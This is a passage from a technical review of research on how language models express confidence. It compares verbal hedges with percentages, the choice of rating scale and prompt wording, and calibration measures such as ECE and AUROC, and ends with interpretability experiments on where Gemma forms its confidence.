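| Small trained model, labels from the hedge-writing prompt | 9 |
| Small trained model, labels from people | 7 |

The small models also cost almost nothing to run, while GPT-5 with the earlier prompt cost about $3 for one pass over SimpleQA. But the test probably makes all four methods look better than they are, because for each confidence level Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average among their most careful workers. This left about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 sentences with enough ratings to use. An individual reader's rating will often differ from the average by much more than 7 points. The researchers accept both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

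*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes earlier work by Belém and colleagues, who found that models assign a phrase a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this much less. A judge model with this bias would assign "I think" a higher probability on true claims than on false ones, so the hedges would seem to separate the two better than they do. Masking the claim before the judge reads the sentence should prevent this.

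### How people and models read probability words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated the question ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 human studies. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading because some people read "possible" as near zero and others as near 50%, so few mean 37%.

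Models also assign somewhat higher probabilities than people do to most of the other words. The human values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' values to about 96, so the models are about five points higher on average. If a model's choice of words follows the same scale, readers will slightly underestimate the probabilities its words represent. The difference may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is weak.

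The study also tested whether each model uses words consistently. A model received a number, supplied a phrase for it, and turned the phrase back into a number in a separate query. The average gap between the starting and final numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-5.4 nano, the gap was 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 expected from answering 50 every time. A conversion table is of little use for labels from models this inconsistent, and several of the long-answer studies rely on small models from the same families.

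Asking for an explanation along with the number usually made a model's answers more uniform, but it sometimes backfired. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the exact text of the prompt would appear in ordinary writing.

How people interpret hedges also varies by language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) collected 80 hedged answers in each of seven languages and asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability that each one conveyed. The ranges averaged 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. For about one answer in nine, readers' ranges fell into two separate groups, though in English and Italian a single outlying reader usually caused the split. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher values than English speakers did,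 and Japanese speakers gave the strongest hedges lower values than speakers of any other language. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers for each language, so the wording may explain part of these differences.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this variation by replacing the single number for a hedge with a distribution over readers' interpretations. It uses a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean, α/(α+β), is the average interpretation, and the sum α+β is larger when readers agree more. For example, all readers could take one hedge to mean 0.6, while half take another to mean 0.3 and half 0.9. A fixed table gives both hedges the same value, but their distributions differ. The paper fits the distribution to the whole sentence because hedges can combine, as in "I believe it may". However, the readers in its pipeline are language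 models, which may disagree less than people do, or about different phrases.

### Words against numbers on short answers

In their early comparison on short answers, Tian and colleagues found that numbers worked as well as labels or better overall, even though one method of converting the labels to numbers corrected them with the models' measured accuracy. They called the result surprising because language models were known to have difficulty representing numbers.

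Tao and colleagues compared hedges in the models' own words with percentages, using newer models but again only short answers. When the prompt didn't ask for hedging, most models' wording gave little sign of which answers were wrong. The next table shows results on SimpleQA when the prompt told models to hedge if uncertain. The researchers used their own small model to convert the hedges to numbers.

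| Model | ECE, hedges | ECE, percentages | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
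| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Hedges were better calibrated (lower ECE) for six of the nine models, but percentages ranked answers better (higher AUROC) for five and tied for one. Percentages were better calibrated for the other three models, including GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b. On two easier datasets, NQ-Open and PopQA, these two models' hedges were better calibrated than their percentages but worse at ranking answers.

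The calibration advantage may not mean much. SimpleQA is so hard that GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of it right, so any format that lowers confidence on all answers will improve ECE, even if it doesn't help the reader identify which answers are wrong. The ECE figures also leave out refusals, while the AUROC figures count them as zero confidence. If the instruction to hedge made models refuse more of the hardest questions, that alone could have lowered the ECE.

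Which format worked better depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well and percentages did no better than guessing, while with GPT-5 the result was nearly the reverse. A developer would have to test both formats on the model they plan to use.

Terranova and colleagues also found hedges better calibrated than percentages on multiple-choice questions. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. Percentages had the worst calibration of all the methods, and the probabilities of the answer letters had the best. Both verbal formats sometimes gave a confidence below 25% on a question with four options, which is lower than the chance of a random guess being right.

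The results for hedges and percentages aren't fully comparable, because the ECE for hedges spreads each one over the range of readers' interpretations, while a percentage counts as a single point. The hedge also appeared on a separate line after the answer, so it was more like a label in the model's own words than a hedge within a sentence.

A smaller check used open questions and five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. About 25% of the answers were correct. The hedges had a Brier score of 0.405, which is worse than the score of about 0.19 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.25. The check compared hedges with token probabilities but not with percentages, so the evidence that hedges do better than percentages comes only from multiple-choice questions.

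### Hedges in long answers: UNCLE

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of free hedges in long answers. A typical request is to introduce the film *The Godfather*, including its director, producer, cast, release date and several other facts. Because each request specifies the facts to include, the researchers could take the correct answers from Wikidata in advance and also ask about each fact in a separate short question. The benchmark has about 4,000 requests for long answers and over 20,000 short questions about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

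To find out what a model knows, Yang and colleagues ask each short question five times. A fact counts as known if at least one answer is correct. The model then writes its long answer with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of, and GPT-4o marks each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The benchmark has five measures:

- **Unknown to uncertain rate:** the share of unknown facts that the model hedges.
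- **Uncertain accuracy:** the share of hedged facts that are unknown.
- **Known to correct rate:** the share of known facts that the model states correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** the share of facts stated without a hedge that are correct.
- **Expression accuracy:** the share of all facts that are either known and stated correctly or unknown and hedged.

The benchmark counts each fact as either hedged or not, however strong the hedge, so it doesn't use ECE or AUROC. The table shows three of the measures for five of the ten models, as percentages, with long answers before short ones.

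| Model | Unknown facts hedged | Hedges on unknown facts | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0 / 3.1 | 14 / 5 | 87 / 95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 / 2.8 | 8 / 3 | 96 / 97 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8 / 2.9 | 29 / 7 | 95 / 96 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8 / 1.9 | 40 / 25 | 85 / 93 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0 / 4.1 | 58 / 31 | 80 / 86 |

GPT-4's 6% was the highest rate of any model in long answers, but its hedges were placed no better than chance. The other scores imply that GPT-4 didn't know about 15% of the facts, and 14% of its hedges were on those facts. Llama-3-70B hedged very few unknown facts, but 40% of its hedges were on them, compared with about 23% by chance. The paper's table shows that hedges from the six open models were more accurate than those from the four closed ones, although one passage in the text states the opposite. The open models did better partly because they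 had more unknown facts.

UNCLE counts a fact as known if the model gets it right in at least one of five attempts, and this loose definition makes the hedges look worse than they are. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly each time has an 83% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right. Hedging on such a fact would be reasonable, but UNCLE would usually count the hedge as misplaced. The definition can't explain the low hedging rate on unknown facts, because the model failed all five attempts on those.

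The same instruction produced little more hedging in short answers. Eight of the ten models hedged a larger share of unknown facts in short answers than in long ones, but no model exceeded 5.4%. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt made the gap much wider. Llama-3-8B went from hedging 1% of unknown facts to 12.5% in long answers, and from 2% to 86% in short ones. In short answers it hedged almost everything, and the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 89% to 23%, compared with a drop from 82% to 76% in long answers. A prompt that greatly increases hedging on short questions may therefore have little effect on a biography.

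After training on long answers, the same model hedged more of the facts it didn't know (41%), but it correctly stated only 58% of the facts it knew. The low rates with prompting alone therefore don't mean that the model lacks information about what it doesn't know.

### Hedges that match the model's own certainty

The models in UNCLE date from 2024 or earlier. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from research on faithful calibration, which measures whether the wording matches the model's own certainty, regardless of whether the claim is true. If only three of ten newly generated biographies of Anning mention the fellowship, "She may have been a fellow, but I doubt it" is faithful, but a flat statement that she was a fellow is not.

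Liu and colleagues measured this for hedges on ten sets of tasks, including trivia questions and mathematics problems. They used the same score as for confidence tags, on which a constant level of confidence gets about 0.5. They gave every model in the table a prompt designed to make it reflect on its own confidence.

| Model | Average over ten task sets | PopQA | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
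| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly than the small Llama model but had a lower hedging score, so accuracy and faithful hedging evidently don't improve together. On PopQA, GPT-5's hedges were no more faithful than a constant level of hedging would be. Without the special prompt, the Llama model averaged 0.60 and Qwen3-8B 0.54, so the prompt helped both only moderately.

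The smaller differences call for caution because the score depends on how a person or model interprets the hedges. Studies of faithful calibration have generally used a model as the judge, and Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was typically off by 17 points with this kind of judging prompt. An error of that size could easily affect a gap as small as that between 0.61 and 0.67. Most of the task sets also have short answers, so these scores can't show whether newer models hedge better in biographies than the models in UNCLE did.

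### Calibration judged by the reader

Band and colleagues define calibration by what a reader concludes from the text. Someone reads a text $z$ and later faces a question $x$ that the text helps to answer. The reader gives each possible answer $y$ a probability, $f(x,z)_y$. The text is calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version of the definition, this means that

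$$\Pr\Bigl(Y=\arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\Big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y=\beta\Bigr)=\beta \quad\text{for every } \beta,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer. In words, when readers give their top answer a probability of 0.7, it should be correct 70% of the time. A biography might state that Anning probably came from Lyme Regis but may have come from Charmouth. If the reader gives Lyme Regis 0.7, this forecast counts along with all the others at 0.7, from other texts and other questions.

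The definition treats percentages, hedges and lists of alternatives alike. It suits texts that people use to make decisions, because it can be shown mathematically that a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the expected loss from each possible decision. But under this definition, calibration depends on the reader as well as the text. The same biography could be calibrated for someone who reads "probably" as 0.7 and overconfident for someone who reads it as 0.9.

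The confidence a reader takes from hedged text depends partly on the reader. In the paper's own checks, crowdworkers and Claude 2.0 made forecasts from the same paragraphs, with instructions to ignore what they already knew. Their confidences had a correlation of 0.99 when the paragraphs contained no expressions of doubt, but between 0.62 and 0.63 when they contained hedges and percentages. Crowdworkers agreed better with one another (0.72 and 0.89 for the two models that expressed doubt), but the researchers had selected them with unambiguous examples and dropped five who agreed poorly with Claude, so ordinary readers would probably differ more. Most of the paper's results use Claude as the reader, so they mainly show how well calibrated the text is for Claude.

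The same paper tests an untrained model on long text. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote biographies of 500 people, first without special instructions and then with a request to indicate uncertainty with probabilities. Claude split the text into claims and inferred the confidence expressed in each. With the request, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% and ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.21. More than half of that fall came from the higher accuracy, because plain text counts as fully confident and would have an ECE of 0.24 at 76% accuracy. The stated probabilities contributed the remaining 0.03.

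Worked examples helped more. GPT-4 also wrote paragraphs on the topics of trivia questions, and Claude forecast the answers from them:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE | SciQ: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 78% / 0.22 | 66% / 0.34 |
| Request for probabilities | 78% / 0.21 | 69% / 0.30 |
| Eight ordinary examples | 81% / 0.19 | 72% / 0.28 |
| Eight examples with expressed confidence | 80% / 0.12 | 71% / 0.23 |

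The researchers made the examples in the last row by sampling eight paragraphs on each topic and having a model summarize them. The confidence expressed in each claim depended on how many of the eight paragraphs contained it. The examples showed GPT-4 both how to express doubt and roughly how often doubt is appropriate. A request for probabilities without examples shows neither, which may be why it changed so little.

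### The case for words and the case for numbers

People rarely ask a chatbot to score its answer, and a hedge fits into ordinary prose and can mark a single claim within a sentence. Yeh and colleagues report that people find numerical probabilities hard to reason with. However, an easily read phrase can still mean different things to different readers, who have no way of noticing the disagreement. Careful word choice reduces this problem. According to Petridis and colleagues, different people interpret "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough to support standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Such scales usually include "possible" too, but it would be better to leave it out.

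Percentages need no conversion table, mean the same thing in Hindi and Japanese, and let a program sort claims from least to most certain. For most of the OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested, percentages also ranked answers better than hedges did. But a percentage can look more precise than it is. Terranova and colleagues found that models tend to give multiples of five, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and that these percentages were poorly calibrated. If a model uses only a handful of values, replacing the percentage scale with a short list of phrases, each with its percentage, loses very little detail and gives the reader both the word and the number.

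## Experiments that change only the scale or the wording of the request

Developers who ask a model for confidence ratings often use a 0 to 100 scale and the first wording that comes to mind. Two broad comparisons from 2024, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues and *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* by Yang, Tsai and Yamada, suggested that these choices matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* sums up their findings: models are systematically overconfident, the prompt has a large effect, and no strategy is best everywhere.

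Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that changing the prompt often changes the answers too. The ratings may look better only because the new answers are easier to rate. The experiments below change less at a time, but they all use short answers or single decisions instead of claims from long answers.

### Ratings cluster on a few round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six main models answer 3,136 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model gave a whole number between two bounds. The prompt defined the lower bound as no confidence at all and the upper one as absolute certainty, and only the bounds changed between conditions. These are the results for the standard scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the three datasets:

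| Model | Most common rating (share) | Correct at that rating | Share of top three ratings | Distinct ratings used | Correct overall | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 85% | 21 | 81% | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 79% | 78% | 28 | 76% | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 83% | 89% | 19 | 79% | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 76% | 82% | 24 | 72% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
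| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 79% | 92% | 17 | 78% | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 71% | 90% | 15 | 68% | 0.74 | 0.17 |

No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and three values made up 78 to 92% of each model's ratings. Ratings also weren't comparable across models. Claims that Llama 4 Maverick rated 90 and claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 100 were both right 79% of the time, so a threshold chosen for one model won't work for another.

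Some of these figures are inconsistent, though. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those it rated 100, so about 65% of its wrong answers must have had the top rating. A wrong answer rated 100 can at best tie with a right one. Even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.64 on any of the three datasets, but the paper reports an average of 0.79. Qwen3-30B's figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. At least one column must therefore contain errors. The GSM8K accuracies, 62 to 78%, also look low for models of this generation.

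Other studies have also found clustering. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different percentages when it labelled the sentiment of film reviews, and it gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. Clustering can also occur on a short scale. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave models a scale from 1 to 5, and Mistral-Medium-2508 essentially used only two of the five points on some tasks.

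Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers occur in training text. Their evidence is that two open models put over 92% of their leading token probability on multiples of five when the scale runs to 100. But a model that picks its most probable token will output whichever number has the highest probability, so this result describes the clustering without explaining it.

### What clustering does to ECE and to rankings

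Rater B's ten claims had a different ECE under each way of sorting them into bins. Clustering makes this problem worse, because a single value such as 0.9 can account for over a third of all ratings, and moving one bin boundary past that value puts all of those ratings in a different bin.

The choice of bins has a large effect on ECE in real data. On MMLU, Dai and Wang report an ECE for GPT-5.2 of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. With equal-count bins, Gemini's ratings of 100 would fill nearly seven of the ten, and something arbitrary, such as the order of the file, would decide which of those answers went into which bin. Giving each common rating its own bin avoids both problems.

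Tied ratings are the bigger concern for long answers. If a model rates 68.4% of its claims at 100, two randomly chosen claims will both be rated 100 about 47% of the time (0.684²). In a biography with 20 claims, about 14 would be rated 100. A reader could check the other six first, but couldn't use the ratings to decide which of the 14 to check next.

Ties also leave gaps between the thresholds a user can choose. In the film-review test, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because there was no rating in between. Evaluations can hide these gaps by drawing a straight line between the two points, as if a user could pick any threshold along it. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the straight lines with steps, measuring confidence by agreement among four samples fell from the best of five methods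 to the worst.

They also tested a remedy. A model that writes "95" had some probability of writing an 8 instead of the 9, and a 0 instead of the 5. Their method replaces each digit with its probability-weighted average, so the confidence becomes

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d).$$

The method raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630 on each of four datasets, and the user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject only 28.1% of answers. Breaking ties made thresholds easier to set but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, as the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method also requires token probabilities.

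### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang compare scales with a measure from psychology called metacognitive efficiency. In the experiments it was designed for, a person decides which of two signals appeared and then rates their confidence. A quantity called $d'$ measures how well the decisions distinguish the two signals. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person gave. The ratio

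$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

is 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the decisions and 0 if they don't separate right decisions from wrong ones at all.

The ratio is meant to stop an easy task from making a rater look good. Servajean and Servajean compare two models on different tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC than Mistral-Medium-2508 but a lower $M$, because DeepSeek's task was easier for it.

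The next table shows $M$ for five scales. It includes a seventh, older model that Dai and Wang used only for this comparison.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
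| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model, and the 0–5 scale was worst. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered the main models' average ECE from 0.13 to 0.10 and hardly changed the accuracy of their answers. The ratings also spread out. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's ratings that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%. The 0–10 scale, which is common in studies of long answers, did about as well as 0–100.

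Raising the scale's lower bound to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered $M$ for all six main models, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The models didn't spread their ratings across the new range. On the 60-to-100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings spanned only about three points.

Unusual ranges also did worse than 0 to 100:

- With a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five, and $M$ fell to 0.85.
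- With a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 9% of the time.
- Lowering the top of the standard scale from 100 to 97 reduced $M$ by 0.02 for every model. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor.

### How far to trust the 0–20 result

The 0–20 scale has only a small advantage. Average meta-$d'$ rose from 1.51 to 1.59, which corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.86 to 0.87 under the measure's assumptions. The paper reports the measured AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, so readers can't check whether the ranking improved.

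The measure may also be wrong for these tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that $M$ has no clear meaning for open questions, which lack the two-way decision that $d'$ describes. Applying it to them means computing both parts of the ratio from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli had used $M$ in an earlier version of the paper, and replacing it reversed the finding about how models differ. The criticism seems to apply to Dai and Wang's work, though it isn't aimed at them. None of their datasets consists entirely of two-way choices, and their formulas for $d'$ and meta-$d'$ differ only in the threshold. The published figures also imply a $d'$ of about 2 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 68 to 81%, so dividing by $d'$ makes almost no correction.

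Dai and Wang rescale all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and count those above a chosen cut-off as high confidence, which also makes the scales harder to compare. If the cut-off is 0.9, only a 10 passes on the 0–10 scale, but 19 and 20 pass on the 0–20 scale and 91 to 100 pass on the 0–100 scale. A model could therefore get a different $M$ on each scale just because the cut-off falls in a different place among the numbers it uses most often. Raising the lower bound causes the same problem, since a 95 counts as high confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 but not on one from 60 to 100.

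An independent test in *I-CALM* (2026), a paper about getting models to withhold doubtful answers, found no clear benefit from a 0–20 scale. With GPT-4o mini on PopQA, the ECE was 0.41 on both the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, and the Brier scores were 0.35 and 0.36. A 0–1 scale did slightly better than either, with an ECE of 0.38 and a Brier score of 0.34. But in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), where models rated their confidence in their own verdicts on other text, 0–100 gave better calibration than 0–1. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but there is no strong reason to expect it to help.

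### Rewording the request for the same answers

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* includes the cleanest test of wording. It kept 99 trivia answers from each of two models fixed and had each model rate its own answers again with two new prompts. One was a paraphrase that asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and the other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which the researchers subtracted from 1. The table compares the new ratings with the original post-hoc ratings.

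| Model and new wording | Average change | Answers that moved by at least 0.2 | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Flash, reversed question | 0.043 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, paraphrase | 0.053 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reversed question | 0.066 | 7 | 6 |

If an application hid every answer rated below 0.8, changing only the wording would thus have switched 4 to 9% of the answers between hidden and shown. Neither wording was consistently better. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new wordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. With only eight or nine wrong answers per model, these changes could easily be due to chance.

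The comparison also lacks a repeat of the original prompt. Sonnet ran at its provider's default settings, so some of its ratings might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. DeepSeek ran at a setting that removes most of this random variation, so its nine crossings are harder to attribute to chance.

Other studies report that wording matters little, but they look at averages or correlations. *I-CALM* tested four wordings with GPT-4o mini and found almost the same Brier score and ECE each time. Many individual ratings could still have changed if the rises and falls balanced out. In *Look It Up* (2025), ratings from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet under two wordings had correlations between 0.84 and 0.88 on 100 queries. A wording that lowered every rating by 10 points would leave the correlation unchanged, but could push a large cluster of answers below a threshold.

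Dai and Wang also reversed the ends of the scale, so that the lowest number meant certainty. This lowered GPT-5.2's $M$ on MMLU from 0.94 to 0.91, while telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster changed it by only 0.01. The 0–20 scale kept the same small lead with each wording.

Ratings can be stable without being useful. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measure robustness by how little the confidence in an answer varies across equivalent prompts. Most of the methods they tested on 11 models scored well on this measure, but the same methods often failed to give different confidences to answers with different meanings. A model that rated every answer at 95 would be perfectly robust, so clustered ratings can make a method look more dependable than it is.

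### When the comparison is with token probabilities

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence is better than the probability of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang show that part of the disagreement could come from how researchers compute the token probabilities. They took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They computed each answer's token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had asked for an answer and a confidence.

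| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other, although neither the answers nor the stated confidences had changed. The two ECEs were equal despite a large shift in token probability. It averaged 0.15 after the bare question, which made it underconfident in most cases, and 0.73 after the full prompt, which made it overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt, and even adding a request for a short answer had a large effect.

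A splitter rewrites each claim from a long answer as a separate sentence. The model did not originally produce that sentence in response to any prompt, so it is not obvious which prompt to use when measuring its probability. Abbasli and colleagues used a claim's average token probability as the self-rating for their smaller models, so their results may depend on which prompt they used.

The wording of the rated text also affects stated confidence. Kim and Kang supplied correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, such as a full name and an alias. Confidence was 0.11 higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alias on its list, but only 0.06 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. If the same happens with claims, a splitter that replaces a familiar name with an unusual one could lower a rating more than an actual error would.

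### The missing test on long answers

No published experiment appears to change only the scale or only the wording while a model without extra training rates claims from a long answer. Dai and Wang, Kim and Kang, and *I-CALM* all leave long answers to later work. In the nearest comparisons, Jiang and colleagues varied the scale together with the timing and the text the model could see, and Liu and colleagues retrained their model for each version of the prompt.

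The short-answer results may not carry over to long answers. Claims in a biography concern one person, so a model may give them more similar ratings than it gives to unrelated trivia answers, which would produce more ties. But a model that rates a whole list at once can compare the claims and might spread its ratings out.

A suitable experiment could use 200 long answers with about 25 claims each. The researchers would split and label these 5,000 claims once, and hand-check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones. Each model would rate every claim with 12 prompts, which combine four scales (0–10, 0–20, 0–100 and six phrases with percentages) with three wordings (how likely the claim is to be true, how likely it is to be false, and how confident the model is). Running every prompt twice would show how much ratings change when the prompt stays the same. This takes 120,000 short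 calls per model with one claim per call, or 4,800 if each call covers all the claims in an answer. Inline tags could be tested the same way with the fixed-text method that Zhang and colleagues used to separate scoring from writing.

The main measure should compare only claims from the same answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a confidence that reflected the difficulty of the question and ignored the answer completely still reached an AUROC of 0.83. With $T_k$ and $F_k$ the true and false claims in answer $k$, a version that gives no credit for this is

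$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in T_k}\sum_{j\in F_k}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\bigr)}{\sum_k |T_k|\,|F_k|}.$$

The researchers would also count the tied pairs and the claims that cross a threshold, and resample whole answers to estimate margins of error. If a 0–20 scale helps because it breaks ties, the number of ties should fall and the within-answer AUROC should rise. If the ties fall but the AUROC does not change, the extra numbers on the scale are only noise.

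## Experiments on what the stated confidence is based on

Experiments with scales and wordings show how ratings change, but not what a model bases them on. To find that out, and to learn when the model computes a rating, several studies in 2026 examined models' internals or changed the text around an answer.

If a model forms a confidence in each claim as it writes, an inline tag and a post-hoc rating could both reflect the same information. If it works out a confidence only when a prompt asks for one, the two could differ for many reasons. All of these experiments use short answers, so their implications for biographies are inferred, and some are guesses.

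### Confidence forms right after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested both possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind. The prompt contained a trivia question and the answer Gemma had given earlier, followed by instructions to pick a confidence phrase from a list. The two positions that mattered in this text were the line break directly after the answer and the final colon, after which Gemma writes the phrase. A language model processes text from left to right, so any confidence present at the line break must have formed before the model processed the request for a rating.

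At every position, each of Gemma's roughly 60 layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers intervened on these in five ways:

1. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. The pattern here was the average difference between answers that Gemma had rated high and answers it had rated low. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. One token after the line break, it did nothing.
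2. The researchers hid the answer by replacing its tokens with average values, which sent confident ratings to the bottom of the list. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back.
3. Ablation replaces activations with an average to test whether the output depends on them. At the line break, it partly disrupted the ratings.
4. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had a smaller effect, so this position carries confidence as well as the content of the answer.
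5. The researchers also cut connections between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant position. Cutting it off from the line break changed 21%. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

Together, these results suggest that Gemma evaluates the answer at the line break, stores the result there, and reads it out at the colon when it gives a rating. The line break also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small, with a 0 to 100 scale, and on mathematics and exam questions.

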